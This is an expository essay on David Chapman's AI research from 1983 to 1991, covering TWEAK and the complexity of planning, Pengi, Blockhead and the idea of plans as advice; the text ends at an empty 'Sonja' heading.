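# David Chapman's AI research, 1983–1991: planning complexity, Pengi and Sonja

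## Planning research and the MIT AI Lab in the early 1980s

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s. He came to the field from mathematics. His master's thesis, submitted on 25 January 1985, was about automatic planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a course of action before taking it. MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a revised version that November as a technical report, *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an article based on it in 1987. That year Chapman and a fellow student, Philip Agre, also described Pengi, a program that played a video game without planning its moves. Chapman's doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), presented a successor named Sonja and became a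 book in 1991. He later founded and sold a biotech informatics company, and he now writes about meaning, rationality and AI on several websites, which he describes in *About my sites*.

The laboratory was one of the main American centres of AI research, along with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its director, Patrick Winston, wrote in *AI Research at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* that its primary goal was to understand how computers could exhibit intelligence, and listed work on robotics, vision, learning, commonsense reasoning and natural language. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a memoir of his years there, Agre (1997) recalls that a research project was expected to produce a running program, and that an objection to a theory counted for little until the objector had built something that worked better. Much of the money was military, but supervision was light. Agre spent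 months reading philosophy and literary theory while drawing a student salary from a foundation for military research and later from the Pentagon's research agency. Chapman presented his own criticisms of planning as theorems and programs, the forms that this culture respected.

### Classical planning

A classical planner needs descriptions of the current world and the goal, and a list of the kinds of action available. Before execution begins, it computes a set of steps that leads from the current state to the goal. Researchers usually explained the method with the blocks world, which consists of a table, a few cubes, and a hand that can lift one cube at a time, provided nothing is on top of that cube.

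A state is a set of statements. If block C sits on block A, and A and B both stand on the table, the state contains "C is on A", "A is on the table", "B is on the table", "C is clear" and "B is clear". An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and effects, which add statements to the state or delete them. To move block *x* from block *z* onto block *y*, for example:

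- the preconditions are that *x* is on *z*, *x* is clear and *y* is clear;
- the action deletes "*x* is on *z*" and "*y* is clear";
- the action adds "*x* is on *y*" and "*z* is clear".

The table always has room, so putting a block on the table needs a separate action that leaves the table clear. The rule for computing the result of any action is then

new state = (old state − deleted statements) ∪ added statements.

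Moving C from A to the table removes "C is on A" and adds "C is on the table" and "A is clear". Every other statement stays the same.

The planner must then choose the actions, which is the hard part. Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, but ten can be arranged in nearly 59 million, so a program that tries moves blindly soon has too many possibilities to check. The usual remedy was means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon introduced in their General Problem Solver of 1959. The planner picks a goal that does not yet hold, finds an action that would achieve it, and treats that action's preconditions as new goals. It works backwards until every precondition holds in the starting state. When a choice leads nowhere, the planner backs up and tries another. Researchers call this process search.

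### The Sussman anomaly

Means-ends analysis takes goals one at a time. A conjunctive goal is a set of conditions that must all hold when the plan is finished, and the steps that achieve one condition may undo another. The standard example uses the three blocks above. C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Suppose the planner starts with "B on C". Both blocks are clear, so this takes one move. But A is now under C and B, and the planner cannot free it without taking B off C again. If the planner starts with "A on B" instead, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. B then cannot move onto C until A comes off. In either order, the planner has to undo the first goal to achieve the second.

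A person can easily solve the problem by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B. The first and third moves serve the goal "A on B", while the second serves "B on C". A planner that finishes one goal before starting the next, without disturbing what it has done, therefore cannot find this sequence. If it may undo and redo its own work, it can still build the tower, but starting with "A on B" then takes five moves instead of three.

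Chapman credits the example to Allen Brown, but it has been called the "Sussman anomaly" since Gerald Jay Sussman ended his thesis with it. Sussman's planner, HACKER (1973), took its model of action from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. STRIPS introduced the rule that an action changes only what its description lists. HACKER could deal with the anomaly only by what Sussman called a hack. Two 1974 planners, David Warren's WARPLAN and Austin Tate's INTERPLAN, turned the hack into a regular technique for reordering steps so that one no longer undoes what another achieved.

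Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) went further by dropping the assumption that the steps of an unfinished plan must have a definite order. In a partial-order plan, also called a nonlinear plan, the planner orders two steps only when it has a reason to. It can include "put A on B" and "put B on C" without ordering them, and then look for conflicts. B must be clear before it can be moved, and putting A on B would cover it, so the planner puts "put B on C" first, without having to retract an earlier guess about the order.

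Leaving steps unordered can avoid a lot of work, because a plan with ten unordered steps represents 3,628,800 possible sequences. A planner that requires a full order must choose one of these and backtrack if it was wrong. Chapman believed that partial-order planning could be exponentially more efficient for this reason, but he noted that nobody had proved it; the evidence was intuition and experience with programs.

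NOAH could get stuck on problems that had solutions because it did not back up from bad choices, a flaw that Tate's NONLIN soon fixed. According to Chapman, work on conjunctive goals then nearly stopped until 1982, and the planners that followed were all descendants of NOAH. Sacerdoti had conceded that he developed NOAH's basic operations ad hoc, without trying to justify them. So the most promising line of planners worked on their authors' examples, but nobody had explained when they would work on other problems.

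### Hard problems, impossible problems and the frame problem

To give such an account, Chapman used two ideas from the mathematics of computation. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, whether or not it can find one fast. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem.

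Deciding whether a map can be filled with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match is an example of an NP-hard problem. Checking a finished map takes one look at each border, but finding a colouring can be harder, since fifty countries allow 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. The problem is still easy for many maps. NP-hardness applies to methods that must handle every case, and it doesn't establish how hard the cases found in practice are.

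An undecidable problem is worse, because no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The classic example is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". H's answer about D would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

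The frame problem in AI is the problem of working out efficiently what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. If someone carries block A to another room, a block B sitting on A moves too, while a block left on the floor stays where it is. A person sees this at once, but a program that stores each block's position as a separate statement needs a way to work out B's new position.

STRIPS and its descendants avoided most of the difficulty by assuming that a statement stays true after an action unless the action's description deletes it. The planner therefore never has to reason about everything that stays the same, but whoever writes the description must list every effect in advance. The description can't include an effect such as "everything on top of the block moves as well", because what is on top differs from one situation to the next. In 1985 every efficient general planner had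 this restriction, and Chapman's theorems about his own planner, TWEAK, concern the consequences of trying to remove it.

### Ideas from outside AI

Many researchers treated planning as a theory of people as well as a technique for machines. Agre traces this view to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), in which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram attributed the order in people's behaviour to the order of a plan in the mind. According to Agre, the word "plan" had become so broad that denying that people live by plans sounded to his colleagues like denying that behaviour has any order at all.

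In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman gave the podcaster Brian Marick one of his reasons for doubting that people act by planning. He argued that people often respond to events within a fraction of a second, and the brain is too slow to prove in that time that a series of actions will succeed. The argument is good against planning as an explanation of fast reactions, such as catching a falling cup, but weaker for slower activities, such as organising a trip.

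For a couple of years Agre filled notebooks with notes on routine activities from his own day, such as washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish, and he and Chapman invented terms for the patterns they noticed. To find a better vocabulary, Agre sought out critics of AI, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who pointed him to two bodies of work that AI researchers seldom read.

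One was phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, particularly Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Dreyfus had drawn on Heidegger in *What Computers Can't Do* to argue that formal reasoning depends on practical skill, where AI researchers had assumed the reverse. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), Chapman summarized Heidegger's view as holding that most of life resembles making breakfast and very little resembles chess. *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*, a 1986 paper by Chapman and Agre that Chapman has since republished on his website Meaningness, gives the example of an experienced driver, who thinks deliberately about driving only when something goes wrong. The example describes experience but does not measure it, and Chapman admitted in his thesis that he knew of no careful study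 of how much of life is routine.

The other was ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel set out in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). Its practitioners study how people get practical things done together. *Ethnomethodology* (2017), an encyclopedia entry, stresses that they try to take the participants' point of view instead of an outside observer's. They studied audio and later video recordings moment by moment to see how people greet each other on the telephone or settle a restaurant bill. This work attracted Chapman because it could explain the order in such scenes without guessing at what was in anyone's head.

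Ethnomethodologists also took from linguistics the idea of an indexical expression, one whose meaning depends on the occasion of its use. "Now" and "this" are clear examples. When a newsreader says "and now this!" before a break, the words refer to whatever advertisement comes next. Chapman argued that almost all language works this way, and used an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is useless to someone who is thirsty, but it might be a useful warning to someone about to clean the shelves with a chemical that reacts violently with water.

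The remaining idea came from MIT. In an AI Laboratory memo, *Visual Routines*, Ullman (1983) proposed that people see spatial relations by running short sequences of basic visual operations, such as shifting attention, marking a place or tracing a boundary. A small, fixed set of operations could then produce an unlimited range of judgements. For instance, to tell whether a point lies inside a closed curve, the visual system might spread a kind of colouring outwards from the point, stopping at any line, and then check whether the colour has reached a spot known to be outside. If it has not, the point is inside.

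Ullman chose his operations mainly because they would be useful, and experiments only partly supported them. He later conceded, in *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines* (1996), that simple colouring takes longer on bigger figures, whereas people are about as quick at any size. When Chapman came to build the idea into a program, he found that Ullman had written little about what triggers the right operation at the right moment.

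## TWEAK and the limits of general planning, 1985–1987

Chapman took up planning because he wanted to connect a planner to a learning program. Planning itself did not interest him, so he decided to copy NOAH exactly, having heard that it was the best planner available. He read Sacerdoti's account four times and wrote three versions that misunderstood it before he had a working planner, and even then he could not explain why it worked. Anyone using a planner as part of a larger system needs to know when to trust it, so he simplified the algorithm until he could prove things about it, and named the result TWEAK. He claimed few new features for it. He thought AI research alternated between "scruffy" work, in which people build programs they only half understand, and "neat" work that tidies up afterwards, as TWEAK did for NOAH.

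### The modal truth criterion

A TWEAK plan can be incomplete because some steps have no fixed order or because some contain variables, as in "put A on *x*", where the planner has not yet chosen the block *x*. A completion puts the steps in a single order and replaces every variable with a particular object. Chapman called a statement necessarily true at some point in a plan if it is true there in every completion, and possibly true if it is true there in at least one. Planning ends when the goals are necessarily true at the end of the plan and every step's preconditions are necessarily true just before that step.

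The number of completions grows exponentially with the size of the plan, so listing them is hopeless. Chapman's modal truth criterion gives the answer without a list. A statement *p* is necessarily true at a point *s* exactly when two conditions hold:

- The plan necessarily makes *p* true at some point *t*, which is either *s* itself or a point that necessarily comes before it. Chapman called *t* the establisher. The starting situation can serve.
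- Suppose a step *C* might come before *s* and deletes a statement *q* that might turn out to be the same statement as *p*. Then some step *W* necessarily comes between *C* and *s* and asserts a statement *r* that is the same as *p* whenever *q* is. Chapman called *W* a white knight. If there is no white knight, *C* is a clobberer.

With □ for "in every completion", ≺ for "comes before" and ≈ for "is the same statement as", the criterion reads:

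□ true(*p*, *s*) ⇔ ∃*t* [ □(*t* ≼ *s*) ∧ □ asserted(*p*, *t*) ] ∧ ∀*C* ∀*q* [ deletes(*C*, *q*) → ( □(*s* ≺ *C*) ∨ □(*q* ≉ *p*) ∨ ∃*W* ∃*r* ( □(*C* ≺ *W* ≺ *s*) ∧ asserts(*W*, *r*) ∧ □(*p* ≈ *q* → *p* ≈ *r*) ) ) ]

Suppose that block B is clear at the start and must still be clear when the hand lifts it. The starting situation is the establisher. A step "put A on *x*" that might come before the lift could leave B covered, because *x* might be B. But B will be clear if the step "move A from *x* to the table" must come between the two. If *x* is B, moving A uncovers it again, and if *x* is another block, A never covered B.

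A program applies the criterion by checking one establisher, one suspected clobberer and one candidate white knight at a time. A plan with *n* steps has about *n*³ such triples, or 8,000 for twenty steps, and each takes a modest amount of work. The method is sound because a TWEAK step has the same effects whatever came before it, so a single clobberer is enough to make *p* false. Chapman proved this by constructing a completion in which *p* is false. He put the clobberer before *s* and moved every step that the constraints allowed out from between them.

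The criterion also shows how to repair a plan. If *p* is not yet necessarily true, the planner can pick an existing establisher, add a step that produces *p*, order the clobberer after *s*, choose variables so that *q* and *p* differ, or find a white knight. Chapman reviewed the planners from HACKER onwards and concluded that they all worked in substantially the same way, though they were described in different terms. His own program never used a white knight in the general form, because a simpler repair was always enough.

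### Solving the Sussman anomaly

In the anomaly, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B on C. If TWEAK guesses right at every choice, as Chapman assumes in his example, it proceeds like this:

1. Neither "A on B" nor "B on C" holds, so TWEAK adds "put A on B" and "put B on C", without ordering them. The starting situation tells it that both blocks will come from the table.
2. "Put A on B" might come first and cover B, so TWEAK, like NOAH, orders it after "put B on C".
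3. "Put A on B" requires A to be clear, and C is sitting on it. TWEAK adds "move C to the table" before "put A on B".
4. "Move C to the table" requires C to be clear. "Put B on C" would cover C and might come first, so TWEAK orders it after "move C to the table".

The order is now complete. C goes to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. In real runs TWEAK makes wrong guesses, and it recovers by searching the alternatives, starting with the plans that took the fewest repairs.

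Chapman proved that this search is correct and complete. If TWEAK stops with a plan, the plan solves the problem. If it reports failure or runs forever, no solution exists. For example, if two locked boxes each hold the key to the other, TWEAK needs each key to get the other and keeps adding steps to its plan forever. A user has no general way to tell this from a long search that will succeed. Chapman himself said that the search strategy that guarantees completeness took too much computation for general use.

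A later correction did not affect the guarantee. Chapman had added that swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout the criterion would give a test for possible truth. In 1993 Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Possible Truth* that deciding possible truth is NP-hard, so a fast test could not be right unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning* (Kambhampati and Nau, 1996) gives a small counterexample. Block A is on the table, and a plan contains the unordered steps "put A on B" and "take A off B". By the swapped criterion, A could be on B at the end, because "put A on B" might come last. But that order would begin by taking A off B when it isn't there, so the only order that can be carried out leaves A on the table.

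TWEAK avoids this problem because it relies on necessary truth and checks the preconditions of every step. When it finishes, every order of steps that the plan still allows can be carried out. The original criterion is therefore right about necessary truth, and Nau concluded in *On the Nature of Modal Truth in Plans* that TWEAK is also correct.

### Planning as an undecidable problem

TWEAK finds a plan if there is one, but it may never stop if there is none. Chapman proved that even a better planner could not always stop. His proof uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of squares. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

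Chapman turned each rule of a Turing machine into a planning action. For example, the rule "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and enter state 5" becomes an action with four preconditions: the machine is in state 3, the head is at square *t*, *t* contains 1, and *u* is the next square to the right. The action's effects put the machine in state 5 and the head at *u*, and replace the 1 in *t* with a 0. The goal is for the machine to be in its halting state. A plan for this goal is a record of the machine running until it halts, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. A planner that could always determine whether a plan exists would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

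Chapman pointed out two weaknesses in this result. The starting situation has to describe infinitely many tape squares, which no real planning problem does. The difficulty also comes entirely from how long the plan may be, because the machine's rules allow only one action at each step and the planner never has to undo a bad choice.

A second theorem does not need an infinite starting situation, but it does need more powerful actions, whose effects depend on the situation. Chapman encoded a two-counter machine, which has a finite set of states and two whole numbers that it can raise by one, lower by one or compare with zero. Seymour Papert and Robert McNaughton had shown that such a machine can compute anything computable. Three statements describe its starting situation, one for its state and one for the value of each counter. TWEAK cannot represent the action "add one to the counter", because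 the new value depends on the old one. If a planner's language allows such actions, deciding whether a plan exists can again require solving the halting problem.

Both proofs depend on something infinite. In *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed that planning is decidable if there are finitely many objects and no functions such as "the number after *n*", because the world then has finitely many possible states and a program can in principle check them all. They also settled a case Chapman had left open, where the initial state is finite but the supply of names for objects is unlimited. Planning is then undecidable if actions can delete statements or require statements to be false, and decidable otherwise. Finally, they corrected a common misreading of the two-counter theorem, which some researchers had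 taken to be about actions with "if" clauses although its proof relies on arithmetic.

Planning in a finite world can still be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) showed that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems with a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions and no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most researchers believe they are harder than anything in NP. Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. Solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, although the puzzle's description fits on a page.

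Planning remains hard even when every action is limited to two preconditions and two effects. Bylander also found easy cases, including a slightly modified blocks world. There, a planner can easily find a plan by putting every block on the table and building the towers from the bottom up. This happens to solve the Sussman anomaly in the minimum of three moves, but finding the shortest plan for any arrangement of blocks is NP-hard.

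### Conditional effects

Chapman considered TWEAK almost useless for real-world planning because its actions were too simple. It could barely describe a world of equal-sized cubes, and it could not describe HACKER's world of blocks of different sizes. He wanted to allow actions whose effects depend on circumstances, as well as the indirect effects that STRIPS had ruled out, but the modal truth criterion fails once these are allowed.

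An example that Chapman got from his office mate David McAllester shows how. Suppose a block has room for two others on top. Block D is empty, and a plan contains three unordered steps: put A on D, put B on D, and put C on D. Each step requires at least one free space on D. For A, the initial state establishes this condition, because D starts with two spaces. Putting either B or C on D would still leave one space, so neither step alone violates the condition. By the criterion, then, there is no clobberer and A is certain to have room. But if B and C both go first, they fill D and leave no room for A.

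A program could check sets of steps as well as single steps, but twenty steps form over a million sets. By Chapman's intractability theorem, deciding whether a statement is necessarily true in a partial-order plan is NP-hard once actions have conditional or indirect effects, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

He proved this by turning a logical formula into a plan. The formula combines yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is valid if it comes out true whatever values the variables have. "*x* or not *x*" is valid, for instance, while "*x* or *y*" is not. Chapman wrote the formula as a list of alternatives, any one of which makes it true. In his plan:

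- every variable starts out false, and each has a step that makes it true;
- each alternative has a conditional step that asserts "satisfied" if the alternative holds;
- the plan leaves open which variables become true before the conditional steps run, so its completions cover every combination of values.

Two extra steps mark the beginning and end of the checking. If a variable changes between them, that change asserts "satisfied", so a check disrupted in this way can't make a valid formula appear invalid. "Satisfied" is then true at the end of every completion exactly when the formula is valid.

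Erol and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, this proof establishes co-NP-hardness. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer is easy to check. Here, one combination of values that makes the formula false is enough to show that the answer is "no". The correction changes little in practice, since nobody has a fast general method for the hardest problems in either NP or co-NP.

Chapman took the theorem as evidence that richer actions would make planning exponentially harder, and many researchers agreed. Kambhampati and Nau argue that this does not follow, because a planner never has to decide what is true in every completion. It needs only one order of steps that works, so it can pick any completion of its current plan, simulate it, and stop if the simulation reaches the goal. This is fast even with conditional effects. They cite UCPOP, a partial-order planner of the early 1990s that handled such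 effects with modest work on each plan it examined. The number of plans to examine may still be huge, but that is also true of planning without conditional effects. Erol and colleagues compared planning with and without conditional effects and found no difference in complexity in any of the cases they studied. Kambhampati and Nau add that the mistaken inference slowed work on planners with richer actions.

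### Ways out and faster planners

Chapman listed three ways to respond to his results. Researchers could hope that the cases arising in practice would be easy. He suspected they would not be, but called this an empirical question. Researchers could also accept planners that sometimes produce failing plans, as several already did, or give up on full generality.

He preferred to give up some generality. He had easily found a fast truth criterion for each domain he examined, though a different one each time. He proposed a library of criteria for patterns that recur in many domains, which he called cognitive clichés. One such pattern is a resource, a quantity that some steps use up and others restore. The amount certain to be available is the amount at an earlier point, minus everything that might be used by steps that could come in between, plus everything restored by steps that must come in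 between. For block D this gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 spaces when A's turn comes, so the planner correctly determines that room is not guaranteed. Choosing the order of steps under such limits is still NP-complete, so Chapman expected planners to need further knowledge of the domain.

Since any computation can be written as a planning problem, Chapman proposed the slogan "'planning' means 'computation'", and argued that it makes no more sense to speak of "the planning problem" than of "the computation problem". This is a good argument against expecting one fast method for everything, but a weaker one against planners as such, because programming languages can also express any computation and people still write fast programs in them. He also suspected that people solve problems by improvising, trying something easy and fixing it when it goes wrong.

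Practical results were more encouraging in the mid-1990s. Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, was often orders of magnitude faster than UCPOP and similar planners. It assigns each action to a definite time step, whereas NOAH left the order open, and it uses the time steps to record which combinations cannot work. Its speed made Chapman's belief that partial-order planning had an exponential advantage look much less secure. SATPLAN, by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, used Chapman's kind of reduction in the opposite direction, turning the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a logical formula for a general-purpose solver. Solving such formulas is NP-hard in the worst case, but the solvers quickly handled many of those from planning problems.

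A few years later, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's planner FF used an easy case of planning to estimate the distance to the goal. It calculates the estimate as if actions never deleted anything. Bylander had shown that finding a plan is fast under this assumption if actions also never require a statement to be false. FF searches outwards from the current state until it finds a state with a better estimate, moves there and repeats. According to *The GRT Planning System*, which describes a competing planner, FF stood out at the 2000 planning competition.

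These programs showed that many of the problems researchers cared about were far from the worst case, so Chapman had been too pessimistic about the chances of avoiding it in practice. The worst-case theorems still hold, and each program can still fail on some problems. Graphplan was fast, but it used the same simple kind of action that Chapman had found inadequate for the real world.

Theoretical work still builds on results from the 1990s. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) start from Bylander's work in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, and nobody yet knows whether planning is in NP when every action has just one precondition and one effect. In practice, general language models now compete with specialised planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360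 new planning tasks, while the best specialised planner solved 234. The specialised planners needed far less computing power, however, and were still much better at finding shortest plans.

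## Pengi and Sonja: acting without plans, 1985–1991

Chapman's theorems gave him a reason to look for an alternative to planning, and Agre's notebooks on everyday life suggested one. Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), describes a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. People usually put a washed bowl back on top of the stack, so over the weeks the bowls they use collect at the top and the rest sink. This order comes from the habit of putting bowls away, without anyone planning to sort them. A party that uses every bowl scrambles the stack, and then the sorting gradually starts again.

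Agre used "routine" to mean a regular pattern of this kind between a person and their surroundings. Routines can also improve without a plan. One winter Agre began leaving his coat on a filing cabinet outside his office, and its edge caught in the door. Over the next three days, he applied what he had learned a little earlier in the routine each time. On the second day the coat caught again, but he knew at once what was wrong. On the third he moved it as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put it down well clear of the door.

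Agre's first program based on these ideas was the running argument system. At every moment it weighs the reasons for and against each possible action and decides afresh what to do. Reasoning from scratch each time would be slow, so the program records what each conclusion depended on and reuses the conclusion when the same conditions return. This saves work only if most moments resemble earlier ones, so it relies on Agre's claim that life is almost entirely routine.

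Chapman credited Agre with most of the central insights in their joint work. Chapman wrote the program that made the work known, and Agre thanked him for it in his own thesis. Chapman also proposed using a video game, an idea Agre took a while to accept. They would have preferred to simulate someone making breakfast, but could not simulate that adequately.

### How Pengi works

Agre and Chapman (1987) presented Pengi, a program that acts as if it had plans but has neither plans nor an explicit model of its world. It plays a version of the arcade game Pengo that Chapman recreated from memory. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice blocks. Bees generally head for the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, and they can kill it by stinging it at close range. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block, which slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin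 it hits.

One of Pengi's two main parts is a visual system with about twenty operations, such as finding a bee, checking whether two things line up, and checking whether the space between them is empty. The system also has six markers. A marker placed on a moving object follows it, and most of the operations apply only to marked objects. The visual system is a simulation that reads its answers from the game's data, with no camera or image processing.

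The central system is a circuit of several hundred logic gates. On each tick of a clock, the gates take in the visual system's results, most of them a yes or no, and produce a move for the penguin and requests for the next visual operations. The gates have no memory. Pengi's only record of the past is the position of its markers and the previous tick's results, which a delay line holds so that the circuit can determine what its earlier requests were about.

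Pengi can use such a small circuit because of how it represents things. A conventional program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34, and keep an updated record of each one. Pengi uses deictic representation, which picks things out by their relation to the player and its purpose, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the block I am kicking". When a marker moves from one bee to another, the same gates deal with the new bee. Pengi therefore doesn't need the variables that a planner uses in general rules about bees, or a way of matching those variables to particular bees. Agre first called this "indexical-functional representation", and Chapman told Marick that he suggested the shorter name.

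The drawback is that Pengi cannot keep track of one especially dangerous bee that looks like all the others. Agre replied that people can hardly do so either, and invited readers to try following one monster in a video game. That is a fair defence for Pengo, but people do need to tell similar things apart, as when they look for their own suitcase on an airport carousel. Agre accepted that names are sometimes useful, but thought they belonged to language and should not be the basis of representation.

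### An attack on a bee

Suppose the penguin, a block and a bee are in a row, with the block in the middle. The penguin is two steps from the block and the bee is four. Both move at the same speed, so the penguin can get there first. Pengi then proceeds roughly like this:

1. Marker 0 has been on the penguin since the game began. Marker 2, which keeps trying nearby moving objects, lands on the bee. This bee is closer than the one Pengi was dealing with, so marker 1, which stands for the current enemy, jumps to it.
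2. Marker 3 tries nearby blocks and lands on the one in the middle. The visual system reports that the block is not moving, that nothing lies between it and the bee, and that the penguin is nearer to it than the bee is. The block will do as a weapon.
3. The penguin is in line with the block but not yet next to it, so the circuit's output is "move towards the block". On the next tick the circuit gets fresh answers to the same questions, and the output is the same.
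4. The penguin is now next to the block. The output changes to "kick", and the block slides into the bee.

If the bee is nearer to the block and heading for it, the block fails the test in step 2, and Pengi has to get the penguin out of the way. If the bee wanders out of line during step 3, the answers change and the penguin stops attacking. Because Pengi acts without a plan, it has nothing to cancel or repair. If the bee comes back, the attack resumes from wherever the penguin is by then.

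The same mechanism can produce longer sequences. When no block lines up with the bee, Pengi can kick one block against another so that it stops in line with the bee, then move behind it and kick it again. Pengi makes the last kick because the penguin, the block and the bee are in the right places, whereas a planner would make it because it was the next step in its plan. Pengi would also kick the block if it had got there by accident. Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, give a simpler case with two rules: run away when chased, and kick through any wall you run into. A penguin that follows them runs and kicks repeatedly, although neither rule mentions repetition.

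The foresight in Pengi's play is mostly the programmers'. Agre acknowledged that he and Chapman had worked out the tactics in advance from their knowledge of the game, and that Pengi has no general way of simulating the future. The program therefore shows that a player can do without planning during the game if someone has already found good tactics, but it does not show where those tactics come from.

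Pengi was also unfinished. Agre, a self-described beginner, rated it a little better than himself and said that it won from time to time. Chapman, an expert at the game, told Marick that it was much worse than a reasonably competent human because he and Agre had given it only a few routines. Pengi had the unrealistic advantage of tracking more moving objects than people can, but vision was still the bottleneck. Different parts of the circuit often needed the same visual operation on the same tick, and the programmers had to set priorities by hand or duplicate the operation. When too much was going on, Pengi had no time to check the other bees with marker 2, and one could come up behind the penguin and sting it. The two men had meant to add more routines, but Agre had to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to move on.

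### Ginsberg's objection and Blockhead

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg attacked choosing actions directly from sensor readings. His main target was Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", which specify an action for every possible situation, but he also described Pengi as an approximate universal plan. He objected that such a plan is far too big. With *n* yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, which is about a million for 20 sensors and about 10³⁰ for 100.

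Compression does not help in general. Even with two actions, there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways of assigning actions to situations. Descriptions *k* bits long can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them, so most assignments need about 2ⁿ bits.

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the count applies to arbitrary assignments, while real tasks have structure. He argued that the same reasoning would prove that vision is impossible because an image has too many pixels, or that a company cannot process its own records. He also replied that a universal plan has no memory, whereas Pengi's markers give it some, so it can act differently on identical sensor readings. He cited John Tsotsos's result that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry needed for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

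Ginsberg had offered a test case, which was to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves a more general version by copying any stack it is shown. It has a cut-down form of Pengi's visual system and a central system of 152 gates, and it works like this:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the bottom of that stack, and then jumps it from stack to stack until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
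2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks it.
3. If anything is on top of that block, it moves the blocks above to the table one at a time.
4. It adds the block to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and goes back to step 2. When that marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete.

Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! ways, or about 10⁵⁶. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its circuit can be small because it never has to identify the whole arrangement. To dig out a block, for example, it only has to detect whether something is on top, not which block it is. Digging through a taller stack takes more steps, but the circuit doesn't need more gates.

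This defeats the count as a general argument against systems like Pengi. Ginsberg showed that most assignments of actions are unmanageable, but Blockhead uses one that is both manageable and useful. Chapman's point about memory is a weaker rebuttal, because it places Pengi outside the class of systems Ginsberg was counting without showing that he was wrong about that class. The 152 gates also don't include the visual system, which does much of the processing and has direct access to the simulated blocks. Stacking blocks is also easy when the solution doesn't have to be the shortest. Chapman called both the problem and the program trivial, and said he had written Blockhead in a day. Each harder task would have to be examined separately to see whether it has enough structure for a small circuit.

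Chapman thought there were better criticisms of Pengi: it was specific to one domain, it did not improve with practice, and it was blind to some kinds of new situation. He considered these faults of the program, not of the research behind it, and hoped that the ability to learn skills from practice might fix all three.

### Plans as advice

Agre and Chapman agreed that people use plans, but in *What are plans for?* (1988) they argued that AI had misunderstood what people do with them. Planning researchers treated a plan as a program that a simple mechanism carries out step by step. Agre and Chapman proposed treating it as communication, like directions from a friend, which the user has to interpret on the spot.

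Their main example is the three-block walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. The directions left out a detour around a fence, a second street to cross and the fact that Essex Street had no sign at that corner. Three people who did not know the area followed them without difficulty, but a robot that executed them literally would have walked into the fence.

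Chapman and Agre also videotaped people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once, often because there was a wall in the way. Players would wait for the next opening, or first kill a monster that would otherwise shoot them in the back. One passed the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. Both players understood the instruction to mean turning left when it made sense, so none of this counted as disobedience.

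If plans work like this, they can be much shorter than the activity they describe, and making them may avoid the difficulties that Chapman had proved for planners. But the person using the plan must already be competent enough to fill in what it leaves out, so the approach moves much of the problem from making the plan to using it. Agre and Chapman also hypothesized that using one's own plan is much like following another person's, but their examples concern only other people's instructions.

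### Sonja

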